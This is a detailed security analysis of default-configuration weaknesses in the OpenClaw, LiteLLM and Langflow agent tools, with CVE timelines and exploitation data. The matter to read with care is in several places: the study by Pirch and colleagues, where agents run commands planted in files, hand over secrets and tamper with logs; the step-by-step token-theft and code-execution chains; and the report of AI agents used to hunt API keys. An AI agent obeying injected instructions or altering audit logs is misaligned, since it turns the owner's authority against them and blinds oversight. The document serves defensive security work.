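CVE-2026-25253 let attackers bypass both the loopback address and the token. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes an attack that needed a single click. OpenClaw's control page, which runs in the owner's browser, stored the gateway token so that the owner didn't have to enter it each time. The page also accepted a gateway address in its own URL and connected to that gateway automatically.

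1. The owner opened a malicious web page, which directed the control page to a gateway address that the attacker had chosen.
2. The control page connected to that address without asking the owner and sent the stored token with the request.
3. The malicious page, still running in the owner's browser, used the token to connect to the real gateway on the owner's machine.
4. The attacker, now an operator with full rights, switched off the safety controls and ran commands.

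Loopback did not prevent the third step because the browser was on the same machine as the gateway. Browsers usually stop a page from one website reading another site's responses, but they exempt WebSockets, the long-lived connections that OpenClaw's gateway uses. The browser only identifies the website that opened the connection, and the server has to accept or refuse it. OpenClaw's gateway did not check which website had opened the connection. A firewall would not have helped either, because the attacker never connected to the machine from outside.

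OpenClaw released the fix in version 2026.1.29 on 30 January. SecurityWeek published the first public account of the attack on 3 February, so owners had four days to update before it became widely known. None of the default access settings at the time removed the need to update.

Other local services had similar problems. GitLab's database lists a flaw in the relay OpenClaw used to control the Chrome browser. The relay listened on loopback but did not require a token, so any website the owner visited could potentially connect to it, read cookies from other open tabs and run code in them. In a separate flaw, some browser-control routes accepted requests from any website.

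Version 2026.2.26 addressed the more general weakness by extending the check of a connection's originating website to other browser clients and slowing down repeated password guesses from web pages. The gateway does not impose a lockout after failed logins from its own machine, because that could block the owner's command-line tools. Without the slowdown, a malicious page that could reach loopback might have kept guessing.

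### Commands without approval, and no sandbox

Once a caller passes these checks, the defaults place few limits on what the agent can do. For a gateway with one trusted operator, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on the host machine without asking. In the May 2026 security guide, OpenClaw's maintainers call this default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The sandbox is also off by default, including in version 2.0, so a command can read or change whatever the gateway's user account can.

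Because of this default, some of the command-filter fixes helped only the more careful owners who had chosen to restrict their agents. In the notes for two of these fixes, OpenClaw explains that the filter is part of an allowlist mode, which is off unless the owner enables it. Owners who kept the default settings had no filter for an attacker to bypass, so those patches gave them no extra protection.

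By May, the maintainers had accepted part of the criticism. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, a post on its blog, calls running without prompts "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use" and describes an automatic mode as an alternative. In this mode, commands that match the owner's list run immediately. For any other command, OpenClaw sends a language model the command, its arguments, the folder and the names of environment variables, but not their values. The model can approve a low-risk command for a single run. If its answer is uncertain or it fails to respond, a person decides.

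The owner has to turn this mode on. The maintainers wrote that they were not changing the default yet but might do so if the mode proved useful. Their stated principle was to protect people without taking away the operator's choice. But turning the mode on by default would also preserve that choice, because owners could turn it off.

### The single-operator argument

The maintainers base their defence on a trust boundary, within which a project treats every person and program as entitled to full control. OpenClaw sets one boundary around each gateway. Anyone who can log in to the gateway or edit its configuration is a trusted operator, and people the owner allows to message the agent share its tools.

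There is a good case for OpenClaw not having a permission system that separates users within one agent. A personal agent is useful because it acts with its owner's authority, and the owner could already run any of the same commands by hand. If several people instruct one agent, it uses the same mail account, files and credentials for all of them. The software can keep their chat histories separate, but it cannot reliably determine whose request a command serves after a model has combined text from all of them. Operating systems have separated users for decades, so two people who need protection from each other are safer with two gateways under separate system accounts than with a permission system inside one agent. People might also rely on a weak permission system and share an agent they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

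The argument also applies to approval prompts, which the maintainers describe as guardrails for what the operator intends, not as isolation. The repeated failures of OpenClaw's command filter support that view. An owner who sees dozens of prompts a day may also stop reading them. Even critics acknowledge this problem. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue among the obstacles to any permission system for agents.

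The critics' main reply is that the operator does not write everything the agent reads. Even if only one person uses an agent, a malicious email or web page can mislead the model into issuing a command that runs with the operator's authority. The maintainers do not count this as a vulnerability unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox, but the default settings include no approval rule or sandbox. Pirch and colleagues argue that designers should treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats its users, and that security should not depend on the owner's expertise.

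The critics also have a point about how people use the software, since the maintainers' own guide discusses company teams that share an agent over Slack. Version 2026.2.24 added an audit check for gateways that are likely to have several users, and the accompanying advice for deliberate sharing is to sandbox every session. Shared sessions in version 2.0 have controls over who may read, suggest or take part, but Pogorelec reports that the project openly says these controls are not a security boundary.

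The maintainers' argument is a convincing reason not to promise isolation between people who share a gateway, but a much weaker reason to leave the sandbox off. If the real protection comes from separation enforced by the operating system, turning the sandbox on by default would give every owner some of that protection. The better reasons for the current default are that OpenClaw's sandbox uses Docker, which many owners do not have, and that an agent confined to a container cannot do some of the jobs people install it for. The sandbox in Nanobot, a smaller agent, is also off by default, because it works only on Linux.

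### Attacks on four agents with different isolation

Pirch and colleagues, from two German research institutes and TU Berlin, tested how much isolation matters by attacking OpenClaw and three similar agents. IronClaw is a rewrite that aims mainly for security and runs many tools in small sandboxes. Nanobot has a deliberately short codebase. NemoClaw, from the chip company Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a locked-down container with a network traffic filter. The researchers used the recommended defaults where possible but switched on Nanobot's optional sandbox.

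The researchers devised 16 attacks. In 11, the attacker had permission to message the agent. The other five mainly used a malicious skill, an add-on that gives an agent new instructions and sometimes new programs. Each agent ran on a virtual machine that was reset before every attack. The researchers monitored the machine's kernel for the forbidden action instead of relying on the agent's account of its actions. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All the agents used the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B.

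The table gives the number of successful attacks, leaving out those that did not apply because an agent lacked the relevant feature.

| Type of attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected or downloaded commands | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Crossing between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reaching the agent's code, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
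| Contacting other people or websites | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Tampering with logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The comparison between OpenClaw and NemoClaw is the most informative because both contain the same agent. NemoClaw's container and filter stopped five attacks that worked on plain OpenClaw: replacing the agent's code, reading its environment variables, collecting a secret from the home folder, changing its settings and making it fetch an arbitrary web page. This shows what protection owners lose when the sandbox is off. The container did not keep one user's data from another, since both users were talking to the same agent inside it. That supports the maintainers' view that people who mistrust each other need separate gateways.

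OpenClaw's result of 16 successful attacks out of 16 overstates its weakness, because under its trust model many of the 11 attacks by a permitted sender are normal use by someone the owner has chosen to trust. In the test closest to the situation of an owner who uses OpenClaw alone, the agent was given a file containing a hidden instruction to run a command. After reading the file, the agent ran the command with Qwen, but not when the researchers repeated the test with two Gemini models and GPT-5.5.

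The choice of model affected the OpenClaw results more generally. Nine attacks worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and five with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, all five attacks on OpenClaw's code, settings and secrets failed, as they had against Nanobot's sandbox. The researchers did not rework the OpenClaw attacks for each model, so a more persistent attacker would probably have succeeded more often. The protection also depended on the model's refusals, so it could disappear if the owner switched to a cheaper model. Against IronClaw, six or seven attacks succeeded whichever model it used.

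### What users reported

Akhond and colleagues at York University in Canada studied problems that people reported outside the laboratory. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 GitHub issues with a security label. Two language models selected 1,218 Reddit posts as possibly relevant, and human reviewers kept 162 of those posts and 180 of the GitHub issues. The reviewers then labelled each report with one or more types of software weakness from a standard list.

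The 342 reports yielded 521 labels. Problems with access control made up 35.3%, exposure of sensitive data 18.4% and injection of untrusted content 16.7%. Network weaknesses made up only 4.2%, but that figure leaves out many of the cases that the listening address affects, because the researchers counted exposed gateways without proper access control as access-control problems.

The percentages measure how often people wrote about each problem, not how often it occurs. The team did not test whether the reported weaknesses were exploitable. Reddit users are more likely to post about a dramatic failure, such as an agent sending messages from their accounts without permission, than about a setting that has not yet caused trouble.

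The replies on Reddit show how owners tried to make up for the permissive defaults. The researchers extracted 543 suggestions from 315 comments. The most common suggestion was to limit the agent's access (27%), followed by isolating it from the rest of the machine (17%). Reducing network exposure and keeping a person in control of risky actions each accounted for 10%.

One commenter told others never to run OpenClaw directly on a machine and to use a Docker container with read-only permissions instead. This is sensible advice because it limits the damage a misled agent can do. But the gateway, which listens on loopback when run directly on a machine, now listens on 0.0.0.0 in a container. An owner who follows the advice and publishes the port in Docker's short form therefore exposes the gateway to the network, even though their files are protected from the agent.

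## LiteLLM: an example administrator key left in place

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that organisations run between their agents and the companies that provide the models, whereas OpenClaw's gateway usually serves one person. Programs send requests to LiteLLM in a single format, and LiteLLM translates them for more than 100 model providers. The organisation can then set budgets, filter prompts and track spending in one place. LiteLLM also connects agents to tools such as databases and GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it has data on.

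### What the master key controls

LiteLLM stores an API key for each model provider, so the people and agents that send requests don't need those keys. Instead, LiteLLM issues them virtual keys, each of which can have a spending limit and a list of permitted models. Anyone who has the master key can create virtual keys, change the gateway's settings and, by default, log in to the administration website. LiteLLM's *Quickstart* advises owners to treat the master key like a root password.

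LiteLLM checks callers' credentials only if the owner has set a master key, as Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* points out. Before version 1.82.0, released in February 2026, leaving out this one line of configuration gave every caller full administrator rights to the gateway.

An administrator can read the stored provider keys and the prompts and answers that pass through, and can run up bills on the organisation's model accounts. In Wiz's tests, the testers could also collect a cloud machine's own credentials, because LiteLLM lets an administrator forward requests to any address, including the internal service that issues them. LiteLLM treats administrators as trusted and has not changed this feature. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) found no report of anyone using it against a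 real installation.

### Wiz's scan of February 2026

Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways through Shodan and tested whether each accepted `sk-1234`, the example master key in LiteLLM's setup guide. Of these, 294 (9.6%) accepted it. Most counts of exposed instances don't include a test like this.

Two different mistakes produced that figure. The owners of 191 of the 294 gateways had set no master key, so any string would have worked. The other 103, about 3.4% of all gateways scanned, used the guide's key. Leaving a working example out of the guide might have prevented those 103, but preventing the other 191 required the software to behave differently when the key was missing.

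Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 instances, but it believes most were honeypots or test systems. Honeypots may accept `sk-1234` on purpose, so neither the total nor the share of open gateways would be comparable with February's. The Hacker News reported in September that there was no current figure. The February sample may also have included some honeypots, and it left out gateways on internal company networks, where `sk-1234` would work for any employee or intruder.

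Attackers were trying the key. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* analyses 569 requests for one administrator function, which the research group's decoy servers received between 15 April and 24 May. The senders tried 47 different keys, including `sk-1234` and `sk-changeme`, and 64 requests had no key. On the first day, the decoys received 520 identical requests that checked whether the key worked and whether the server would run code.

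From February to June, the decoys logged about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administrator functions from 73 addresses. Some senders were trying to exploit CVE-2026-35029, a flaw that let read-only accounts change settings. But Zenity Labs saw no read-only keys in use, and the great majority of requests came with no key or a well-known one. The patch would have made little difference on a gateway that accepted a well-known key as its master key, because anyone with the master key is allowed to change settings.

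According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, Amazon's decoys recorded a campaign in which attackers used AI agents to look for API keys on exposed servers running LiteLLM or Dify, a tool for building AI applications. Decoys show what attackers attempt, so these figures don't show how many real gateways they entered.

### How the software and the guide changed

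Version 1.82.0 ended the automatic administrator rights on gateways without a master key. It did not protect owners who had set `sk-1234`, because the login check accepted that like any other master key. In May, a Reddit user complained that version 1.86.0 still had `sk-1234` in its example settings file and did not check for it at startup. The user called this an unpatched flaw with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, in a complaint that OffSeq's *LiteLLM (48K stars) ships with master API key sk-1234* reposted. The login code worked as designed, so there was no coding error to patch, but a startup check could have rejected this publicly known key.

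In July, LiteLLM still offered a quickstart file that set the master key to `sk-1234`, below an instruction to choose a long random value before any real use. The file also published port 4000 in Docker's short form, so anyone who ran it unedited on a rented server without a separate network firewall put the gateway on the internet with a publicly known key. The example was still in the setup guide on 9 September.

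By late November, LiteLLM had rewritten the guide. One of the commands now generates a random master key, and the gateway refuses to start without one. Some older open-source projects had adopted this protection years earlier. The instructions for running without a database have a marked placeholder for the owner's key. LiteLLM's *Gateway Quickstart*, a separate guide for installing without Docker, has also used `sk-1234` in its sample configuration, for a gateway that listens on 0.0.0.0.

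Owners who copied the old file in July still have `sk-1234` as their administrator key unless they have replaced it. OpenClaw's gateway rejects published example values, but the guide mentions no such check for `sk-1234`.

In version 1.84.0, LiteLLM also tightened the default for routes that owners set up to pass requests straight through to another service. Before this release, these routes accepted callers without a key unless the owner configured them to require one, which only paying customers could do. The routes now require a key by default, and users of the free edition can use the setting too.

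### Who is responsible for an unchanged key

LiteLLM's security policy lists attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as a missing master key, as "explicitly not in scope". The company pays $500 to $1,500 for reports of access to the gateway without a login, but not for cases where the owner never set a key. Wiz includes the old behaviour of treating every caller as an administrator among its main findings, alongside the coding errors. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), which covers Wiz's work, goes further and calls the default key "the more durable problem".

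LiteLLM has a reasonable case. The quickstart file included an instruction to replace the example key, and about nine in ten of the gateways that Wiz tested rejected that key. Maintainers cannot change a setting on someone else's server, and a bounty programme that covered setup mistakes could pay for a separate report on every carelessly configured server.

That is a good reason to limit the bounty programme, but it doesn't settle what the software should do when an owner sets nothing. Maintainers choose that behaviour, and before version 1.82.0 LiteLLM gave every caller administrator rights. By changing this, the company accepted in practice that it could prevent the mistake. The example key is also close to a default, since anyone who runs the supplied file unedited gets `sk-1234`. In their international guidance, CISA and its partners ask manufacturers to avoid default passwords for this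 reason.

The exclusion can also make a flaw look less serious than it is for some owners. CVE-2026-59821 concerned guardrails, small programs that administrators add to inspect prompts and answers. LiteLLM ran a newly saved guardrail without the restrictions it applied when testing one. OSV's *LiteLLM* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, rates the flaw's severity at 2.1 out of 10, assuming that the attacker already has high privileges. But according to the same advisory, a gateway without a master key could treat any caller as an administrator. Wiz demonstrated that the flaw let a stranger run code with full rights inside such a gateway's container. The low score is fair for a gateway with a strong key, but 294 of the gateways in Wiz's sample did not have one.

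The example key can persist longer than LiteLLM's coding errors because updates don't remove it. An owner could have installed every LiteLLM patch of 2026 and still have `sk-1234` as the administrator key. It is also the easiest problem to fix, because the owner can change the key without upgrading, and LiteLLM could make the gateway refuse that value at startup. The key is not necessarily the more harmful problem, though, because some of the coding errors endangered gateways whose owners had chosen strong keys.

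### Flaws that a strong key did not stop

The table lists six of the flaws that LiteLLM fixed in 2026 and shows, for each one, whether a strong master key would have kept out an attacker who had no other credential.

| Flaw | What went wrong | Fixed in | Would a strong master key have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | Callers could interfere with a database query in the key check | 1.83.7 | No |
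| CVE-2026-59822 | MCP connections accepted invalid credentials | 1.84.0 | No |
| CVE-2026-35030 | Callers could bypass one optional login method | 1.83.0 | No, but the method is off by default |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Users could run commands through a test function | 1.83.7 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-40217 | Code could escape the guardrail tester's sandbox | 1.83.10 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-59821 | Saved guardrails ran without restrictions | 1.82.0 | Yes |

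CVE-2026-42208 was an SQL injection, a flaw that lets text from a caller become part of a database command. It was in the code that verifies keys, which must process a request before the gateway has identified the sender. LiteLLM learned of it through its bounty programme and released a fix before publishing the advisory. Attackers were exploiting the flaw about 36 hours after a public vulnerability database indexed it. Only the patch or a restriction on who could reach the gateway would have protected an owner.

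LiteLLM's MCP connection accepts both LiteLLM keys and tokens from outside services such as GitHub. CVE-2026-59822 arose because the code treated any credential that was not a valid LiteLLM key as an outside token and let the caller in, even if the credential was meaningless. Shriki reports that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of gateways. An intruder could use only the tools that the owner had opened to every key and did not gain administrator access, so a cautious setting limited the damage.

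LiteLLM released a fix about ten weeks before attackers exploited this flaw against Wiz's decoys on 7 July. The CVE was published the next day, and CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue on 2 September. Owners who updated routinely were safe, but there was no public warning for anyone else until after the first recorded attack.

One of LiteLLM's defaults gave better protection against CVE-2026-35030, a flaw that LiteLLM rated Critical. The flaw affected only gateways that used an optional login method based on signed tokens. That method is off by default, so most owners were safe even if they did not know about the flaw.

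The other three flaws in the table required a valid key or administrator access, which may be why the senders who tried to exploit the guardrail tester guessed so many master keys. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that Wiz's decoys also recorded attackers using CVE-2026-42271 to install a cryptocurrency miner.

The fix for the guardrail tester replaced a list of forbidden words with a sandbox designed for Python code. This was more thorough than some of OpenClaw's fixes, which used longer lists.

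### New routes in four successive versions

The security company STAR Labs spent the spring of 2026 preparing to attack LiteLLM at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* describes how the team found a way to run code on the gateway's server, lost it to a patch or a contest rule, and found another. For the last three versions in the table, the team assumed that the attacker had an ordinary user's key, an assumption the organisers had confirmed.

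| Version | Stable release | Route, in outline | What closed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82.3 | 17 March | A stranger became an administrator if an optional setting was on | The organisers ruled out the setting, and patches followed |
| 1.83.7 | 19 April | A user gave their own account administrator rights | A limit on what users could change in their accounts |
| 1.83.10 | 28 April | A user obtained an administrator's key through the invitation system | A further identity check on invitations |
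| 1.83.14 | 2 May | A user obtained the master key through a logging setting | A check on logging settings before the gateway saves them |

STAR Labs' routes to administrator rights in LiteLLM versions 1.83.7 and 1.83.10 began with the same two flaws. LiteLLM had blocked the last step but left the earlier ones open, so STAR Labs only had to find a new last step. When LiteLLM fixed the invitation system, STAR Labs read the code change as soon as it appeared and looked for anything LiteLLM had missed.

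The route through version 1.83.14 used a mistake that LiteLLM had fixed elsewhere about two weeks earlier. That fix stopped callers from using a logging setting to refer to the server's secrets, but only when the setting arrived with a request to a model. A user could still refer to a secret by saving the same setting with a virtual key. OpenClaw's maintainers similarly fixed a mistake with sender names in one chat adapter but left it in others.

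STAR Labs could not register in time because of limits on entries. The team later learned that the contest had used a maintenance release of 1.83.14 without the latest fix, and adapted its route to that release.

Each patch broke the route that STAR Labs had built, but the team quickly replaced the broken parts, even though LiteLLM was putting out stable releases only four to nine days apart. All four versions of the route ended by running code with an administrator's powers, and LiteLLM deliberately lets administrators start certain programs. Security therefore depended heavily on dozens of separate checks that kept ordinary users from becoming administrators. STAR Labs started with more access than a stranger would have, except in the first version, where the default setting already blocked the route.

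LiteLLM kept finding and fixing flaws at a high rate. In *August Townhall Updates*, its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer, counted 79 security fixes in one month, 25 of them to access control. They also said that LiteLLM applies security fixes to its last four release lines, so owners can get them without moving to the newest version. In October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported more flaws and relayed advice to patch immediately.

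### A leaked master key and the release of 21 October

LiteLLM's own staff also left a master key in use when they should have replaced it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company accidentally published a configuration file in a public code repository on 27 May 2026. The file contained the master key to an installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool through which agents proposed code changes on GitHub. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and identified the exposed keys that needed revoking, but never revoked the master key.

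On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token that the platform used. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted its permissions. The attacker therefore gained control of all the company's repositories, including the one that publishes releases, and then stole tokens from two engineers.

LiteLLM's releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in its office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to ship fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the release repository's protections, then used stolen tokens to start and approve a malicious version, 1.107.0. Wang notes that an attacker with the owner's access could have removed the stricter rule anyway.

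The malicious version went out at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM froze the Python package at 13:23 and had removed the container images by 14:20. The malware stole credentials from machines that ran it. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads and that the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. Far fewer than 49,000 organisations were probably affected, because automated build systems often download the same package many times.

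Like OpenClaw's shared token, the master key gave full control to anyone who held it, though the leak itself was not a problem with a default. A GitHub token limited to proposing changes in a few repositories would have greatly reduced the damage, even with the master key still valid.

The malicious release also shows a risk of patching quickly, since owners who installed the newest version within hours got malware. It was the second such incident of the year. In the first, on 24 March, malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced that compromise to Trivy, a security scanner used in its build system. Waiting a day or two before updating can reduce this risk, but it leaves owners exposed to any flaw that the update fixes.

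After the October attack, LiteLLM removed all but one trusted account from its GitHub organisation. It began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, assuming the attacker had them all. It also replaced the key it used to sign container images.

In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored release-signing key with keyless signing, in which the build system proves its identity and receives a short-lived certificate for each signature. This leaves no permanent signing key to steal. Keyless signing probably would not have exposed the October release as a fake, however, because LiteLLM's real release system built and signed that version on the attacker's instructions.

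### Private fixes before publication

After the October attack, LiteLLM also introduced a private registry for patched versions. When it fixes one of its most severe flaws, organisations with access to the registry get the new version first, and LiteLLM publishes the fix and the advisory after they have had time to install it. The company argues that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to develop an attack before most users have upgraded. It says it will still release every security fix publicly.

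Trail of Bits has finished reviewing LiteLLM under Patch the Planet, the same programme that covered OpenClaw. LiteLLM plans to release the resulting large batch of fixes over three to four weeks. Most will go straight into public releases, but the most severe will go to the registry first.

LiteLLM is right that public fixes help attackers. STAR Labs planned one of its routes by reading a fix, and attacks on CVE-2026-42208 began within two days of its listing. But the private version must stay private. Anyone with access to the registry can compare the old and new code, so a leak would give attackers the same information while most owners had no patch to install.

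Owners without access wait longer for a fix than they would if LiteLLM published each one as soon as it was ready, and they cannot know that they are waiting. Until then, they can protect themselves only with measures that don't depend on knowing the flaw, such as keeping the gateway off the public internet and limiting what its stored credentials can do.

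## Langflow: repeated code execution without a login

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents by dragging components, such as a language model, a database or a web search, onto a canvas and connecting them into a "flow". People or other programs can then run the flow over the network. DataStax bought Langflow in 2024. IBM announced in 2025 that it was buying DataStax, and it now publishes security bulletins for Langflow. Like LiteLLM, a Langflow server stores keys for model providers and any other services its flows use.

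### Running code as an intended feature

Each component is Python code that users can edit or write themselves, and Langflow runs it on the server without a sandbox. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Sunkavally (2025), of the security company Horizon3.ai, calls this "remote code execution as a feature" for anyone who has logged in. Sunkavally considered four earlier CVEs against Langflow questionable because they seemed to assume that the attacker already had a login or that the owner had not required one.

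The login is therefore the main protection for the machine. An ordinary user who can run code on the server can also become a superuser, Langflow's term for an administrator, and Sunkavally could not see why the software distinguished between ordinary users and superusers.

For most of Langflow's history, the default settings did not require a login. A setting called automatic login signed in every visitor as the superuser. Langflow's *Sign up and Sign in*, a documentation page from 2024, lists this as the default and explains that it kept the behaviour of versions before 0.5. Anyone who could reach such a server could get a superuser token without a credential.

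### The code-checking endpoint

When a user writes a component, Langflow checks the code for mistakes by sending it to an endpoint, a server address that handles one kind of request. Before version 1.3.0, a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-3248 let callers use this endpoint without logging in, even if the owner had turned login on.

The endpoint picked out the import statements and function definitions in the submitted code and executed only the definitions. Python doesn't run the body of a function until something calls it, but it evaluates the default values of arguments as soon as it executes the definition. It does the same with decorators, which are expressions written above a function to modify it. An attacker could put a command in either place, and the server would run it during the check. Sunkavally used this to make the server return the superuser's name and password in an error message.

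A GitHub user had reported the trick with default values on 27 July 2023, according to Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291*. Another user proposed a fix in November 2024, but it would have broken existing features and was not adopted. Horizon3.ai reported the decorator version in February 2025, and Langflow released a fix on 31 March, 20 months after the original report. The CVE was published on 7 April and a public exploit followed two days later, when Censys showed more than 500 exposed instances. Attackers used the flaw to spread a botnet. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue in May, so the first attack came at most eight weeks after the CVE was published, though its exact date is unclear.

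The patch made the endpoint require a login but did not change how it handled code. Under the default settings, which log users in automatically, a stranger could still get a superuser token and send it to the same endpoint, so the patch did very little to protect exposed servers with those settings. It did block this attack on servers with the login turned on, which Sunkavally believed were most of the Langflow servers on the internet.

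### A web page that took over a session

CVE-2025-34291 let an attacker get past the new login check by using someone else's session. Obsidian Security demonstrated the attack on a server that used HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic:

1. A person who had logged in to Langflow opened a malicious web page.
2. The page made the browser ask the Langflow server for a new session token. The browser attached the person's refresh cookie, which stays valid for a week, because Langflow had marked that cookie as usable from other websites.
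3. The server returned a token, and its default settings let a page from any website read the response.
4. The page sent the token, along with malicious code, to the endpoint that Langflow had patched in March.

The requests came from the victim's browser, so the attack also worked on servers that the attacker could not reach directly. The same was true of the OpenClaw attack that stole a token through the control page.

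Obsidian Security reported the flaw on 29 July 2025. Langflow proposed a change to its web interface the same day, but the change had no effect because the server controls the cookie. Version 1.6.0, released in September, let owners restrict which websites could read responses but kept the permissive default. When Obsidian Security published its findings on 5 December, the latest release was still exploitable with default settings. Obsidian Security explained the delay by saying that Langflow seemed worried about breaking installations whose web interface and server are on different sites.

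Langflow planned two new defaults for version 1.7. One would stop browsers from sending the refresh cookie with requests from other sites, and the other would accept requests with credentials only from websites the owner had named. Langflow's current *API keys and authentication* lists the stricter cookie setting, but it still gives the permissive website setting as the default and warns owners to change it. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-34291 (GCVE-0-2025-34291)* dates the KEV entry to 21 May 2026, more than five months after the CVE was published.

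The website setting also mattered on servers with automatic login. These servers would issue a superuser token, valid for 365 days, to anyone, so a malicious page didn't need a cookie. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) warned in July that any website might be able to steal tokens from Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0.

### Public flows that accepted a stranger's code

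A flow's owner can share it through a public link, for example to offer a chatbot, so the endpoint behind these links has to work without a login. The endpoint was supposed to build the flow stored in the database, but if a caller sent a complete flow of their own, the server built that one instead. Langflow executes a component's code during building, so an attacker's code ran before the flow started. This flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in a different endpoint from the code-checking one, but it also passed code to Python's `exec` function without a sandbox.

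Langflow's remedy in 2025 was a login check, but here that would have stopped public links from working. *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), OSV's copy of the advisory, instead recommends removing the option to send a flow. According to Langflow's current documentation, anonymous callers can no longer submit flow data, and a public flow no longer has access to its owner's credentials or files by default.

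Langflow published the advisory on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the company's decoy servers recorded the first attack about 20 hours later. Over the first 48 hours they logged attacks from six addresses, four of which sent identical test code and probably belonged to one operator. Other attackers copied environment variables and settings files, which usually hold a Langflow server's keys.

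Attackers had more than a description to work from, although Sysdig presents the 20 hours as the time they took to build an exploit from one. OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified 11 minutes after publication, contains a complete working request. *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026) had already outlined the same attack on 10 February, five weeks before the advisory. Sysdig set up its decoys only after the advisory, so they could not have recorded any attacks in those five weeks.

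Owners who patched quickly could still be attacked, because Langflow's release notes and two public vulnerability databases wrongly listed version 1.8.2 as fixed. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, tested that version's Python package and Docker image for the software company JFrog, and the attack worked on both. When they published this on 26 March, the flaw was already in the KEV catalogue, and the only fixed version was a nightly development build. Langflow released version 1.9, which fixed the flaw, on 13 April, 26 days after the first recorded attack.

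| Flaw | What the patch changed | What it left in place | Added to the KEV catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code checking requires a login | The check still executes submitted code | May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Other sites can no longer use the refresh cookie | Any website may still read responses by default | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Anonymous callers cannot submit a flow | Signed-in users can still run their own code | Between 19 and 26 March 2026 |

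All three flaws gave attackers a new way to run code, which Langflow does by design. Most of OpenClaw's repeated flaws came from developers making the same mistake in several places, but Langflow's came from three different mistakes. These were a missing login check, a badly configured cookie and an unnecessary input, so a search for code resembling the first would probably not have found the other two.

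### Automatic login and the default superuser

Langflow changed its login defaults in several steps during 2026. Up to version 1.9, an owner who turned automatic login off but did not choose a password got a superuser account whose username and password were both `langflow`. Langflow described these credentials in its documentation as "insecure default values" and announced in the notes for version 1.10 that the software would no longer create or accept them.

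The removal was incomplete. Horizon3.ai's *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* reports that version 1.10.1 and earlier still created the account while automatic login was on. Langflow was supposed to delete the account when the owner turned automatic login off, but kept it if it had a recorded login, and automatic login recorded one during normal use. Owners who required a login could therefore still have an administrator account with a publicly known password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-13446* (2026) rates hard-coded credentials in the same versions 9.8 out of 10 and gives 1.10.2 as the first unaffected release.

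IBM gave the automatic-login endpoint its own CVE, CVE-2026-9103, also rated 9.8. LiteLLM's bounty programme, by contrast, excludes attacks that depend on a missing master key. IBM's approach has a practical advantage, because owners learn of the problem through the same alerts and scanners that report coding errors. IBM told owners to upgrade to 1.10.1, but that version still had automatic login on by default.

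Langflow began requiring a login by default in version 1.13, released on 22 October 2026. The change covers the official Python packages, the source archives for each release and the Docker images. The server now does not start unless the owner sets a superuser password other than `langflow`.

Some older installations will stay open after the upgrade because their settings files explicitly turn automatic login on, which overrides the new default. Turning automatic login off doesn't cancel tokens the server has already issued, so a stranger who collected a year-long token beforehand might still be able to use it.

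The new default can also lock out owners. Under automatic login, Langflow may have generated a superuser password that the owner never saw. An owner who upgrades without replacing it can't log in to the account that holds their flows. The recovery instructions are to turn automatic login back on temporarily, with access restricted to trusted local users, and set a new password.

### What a required login would have stopped

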